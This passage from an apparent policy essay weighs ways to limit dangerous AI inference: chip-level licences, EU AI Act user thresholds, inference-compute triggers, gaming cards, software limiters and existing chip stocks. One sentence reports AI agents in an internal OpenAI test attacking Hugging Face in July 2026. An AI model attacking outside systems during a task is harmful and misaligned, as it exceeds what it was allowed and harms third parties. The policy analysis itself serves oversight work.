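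A licence built into the chip would be more powerful. The chip would stop working unless the authorities renewed the licence, so a smuggled or undeclared chip would eventually become useless, even at a very small site. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that such secure controls would take two to five years to develop, and chipmakers would then need time to put them into new products. Lawful users would also have to trust whoever controlled the licences. A government could use them to shut down a political opponent's computers, and hackers who broke into the system could disable hospitals and banks.

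### Duties based on how widely an AI is used

A government could give more duties to companies that run AI on a large scale instead of restricting their hardware. The EU AI Act already does this to some extent. Its main test for systemic risk is training compute, but Annex XIII lists other factors the Commission can consider when deciding whether to designate a model, including the number of users. The Act presumes that a model has a high impact on the European market if at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it.

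Counting users works for a popular chatbot, but it would miss a company that used thousands of copies for its own research, or a criminal group that used AI against its victims. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 were part of an internal test at OpenAI, so counting OpenAI's customers would have missed them.

A better trigger would be the amount of hardware a company uses for inference, including for its own internal work. For example, a company might have to monitor its AI agents and report incidents once it used more than 1,000 H100-equivalents to run them. Large companies could calculate their usage from records they already keep. Regulators would still need inspections or registered clusters to check the figures, and the duties wouldn't influence anyone who ignored the law.

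### Gaming cards and chips already sold

None of these measures would do much about an AI that runs on one gaming card. Brian Mast, the congressman who sponsored the AI OVERWATCH Act, has said that he would have no business restricting Nvidia's sales if the chips were only for video games. The draft agreement also would not affect small owners, since someone would need 54 RTX 4090s, with 24 GB each, to exceed its memory limit.

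The United States extended its export controls to the RTX 4090 in October 2023. Nvidia soon released a version for China that was about a tenth slower and complied with the rules. A limit would have to be much lower to prevent dangerous inference. If Byrnes's first estimate is right, everything a person knows would fit in 10 GB, less memory than many gaming cards have. Limiting new cards to that level would harm gamers, film-makers and scientists, and it would not affect the cards people already own.

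Restrictions in a card's software may not last either. In 2021, Nvidia started selling gaming cards with a limiter that roughly halved how fast they could mine the cryptocurrency Ethereum. By May 2022, miners could download software that restored the full speed. A limiter for AI would be harder to design, because games and many other programs now use the same kind of arithmetic as AI.

Rules that apply only to new sales don't cover the data-centre chips that companies have already bought. Roughly 20 million H100-equivalents had been sold by the end of 2025. If the world's stock grows tenfold by the end of 2028, as some expect, those chips will provide only a tenth of its computing power, but they could still run about 200 million copies of an AI at 10^14 FLOP/s per copy.

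The draft agreement would require countries to find existing chips as well as track new ones. Scher and colleagues think companies could add controls to existing chips within one or two years if governments already knew where the chips were. MIRI also expects the number of usable chips outside the agreement to fall as they break or become obsolete. This would help against a project that needed the newest hardware to compete with leading companies, but less against a group that only needed an AI good enough for one attack, because better software can make old chips more useful.
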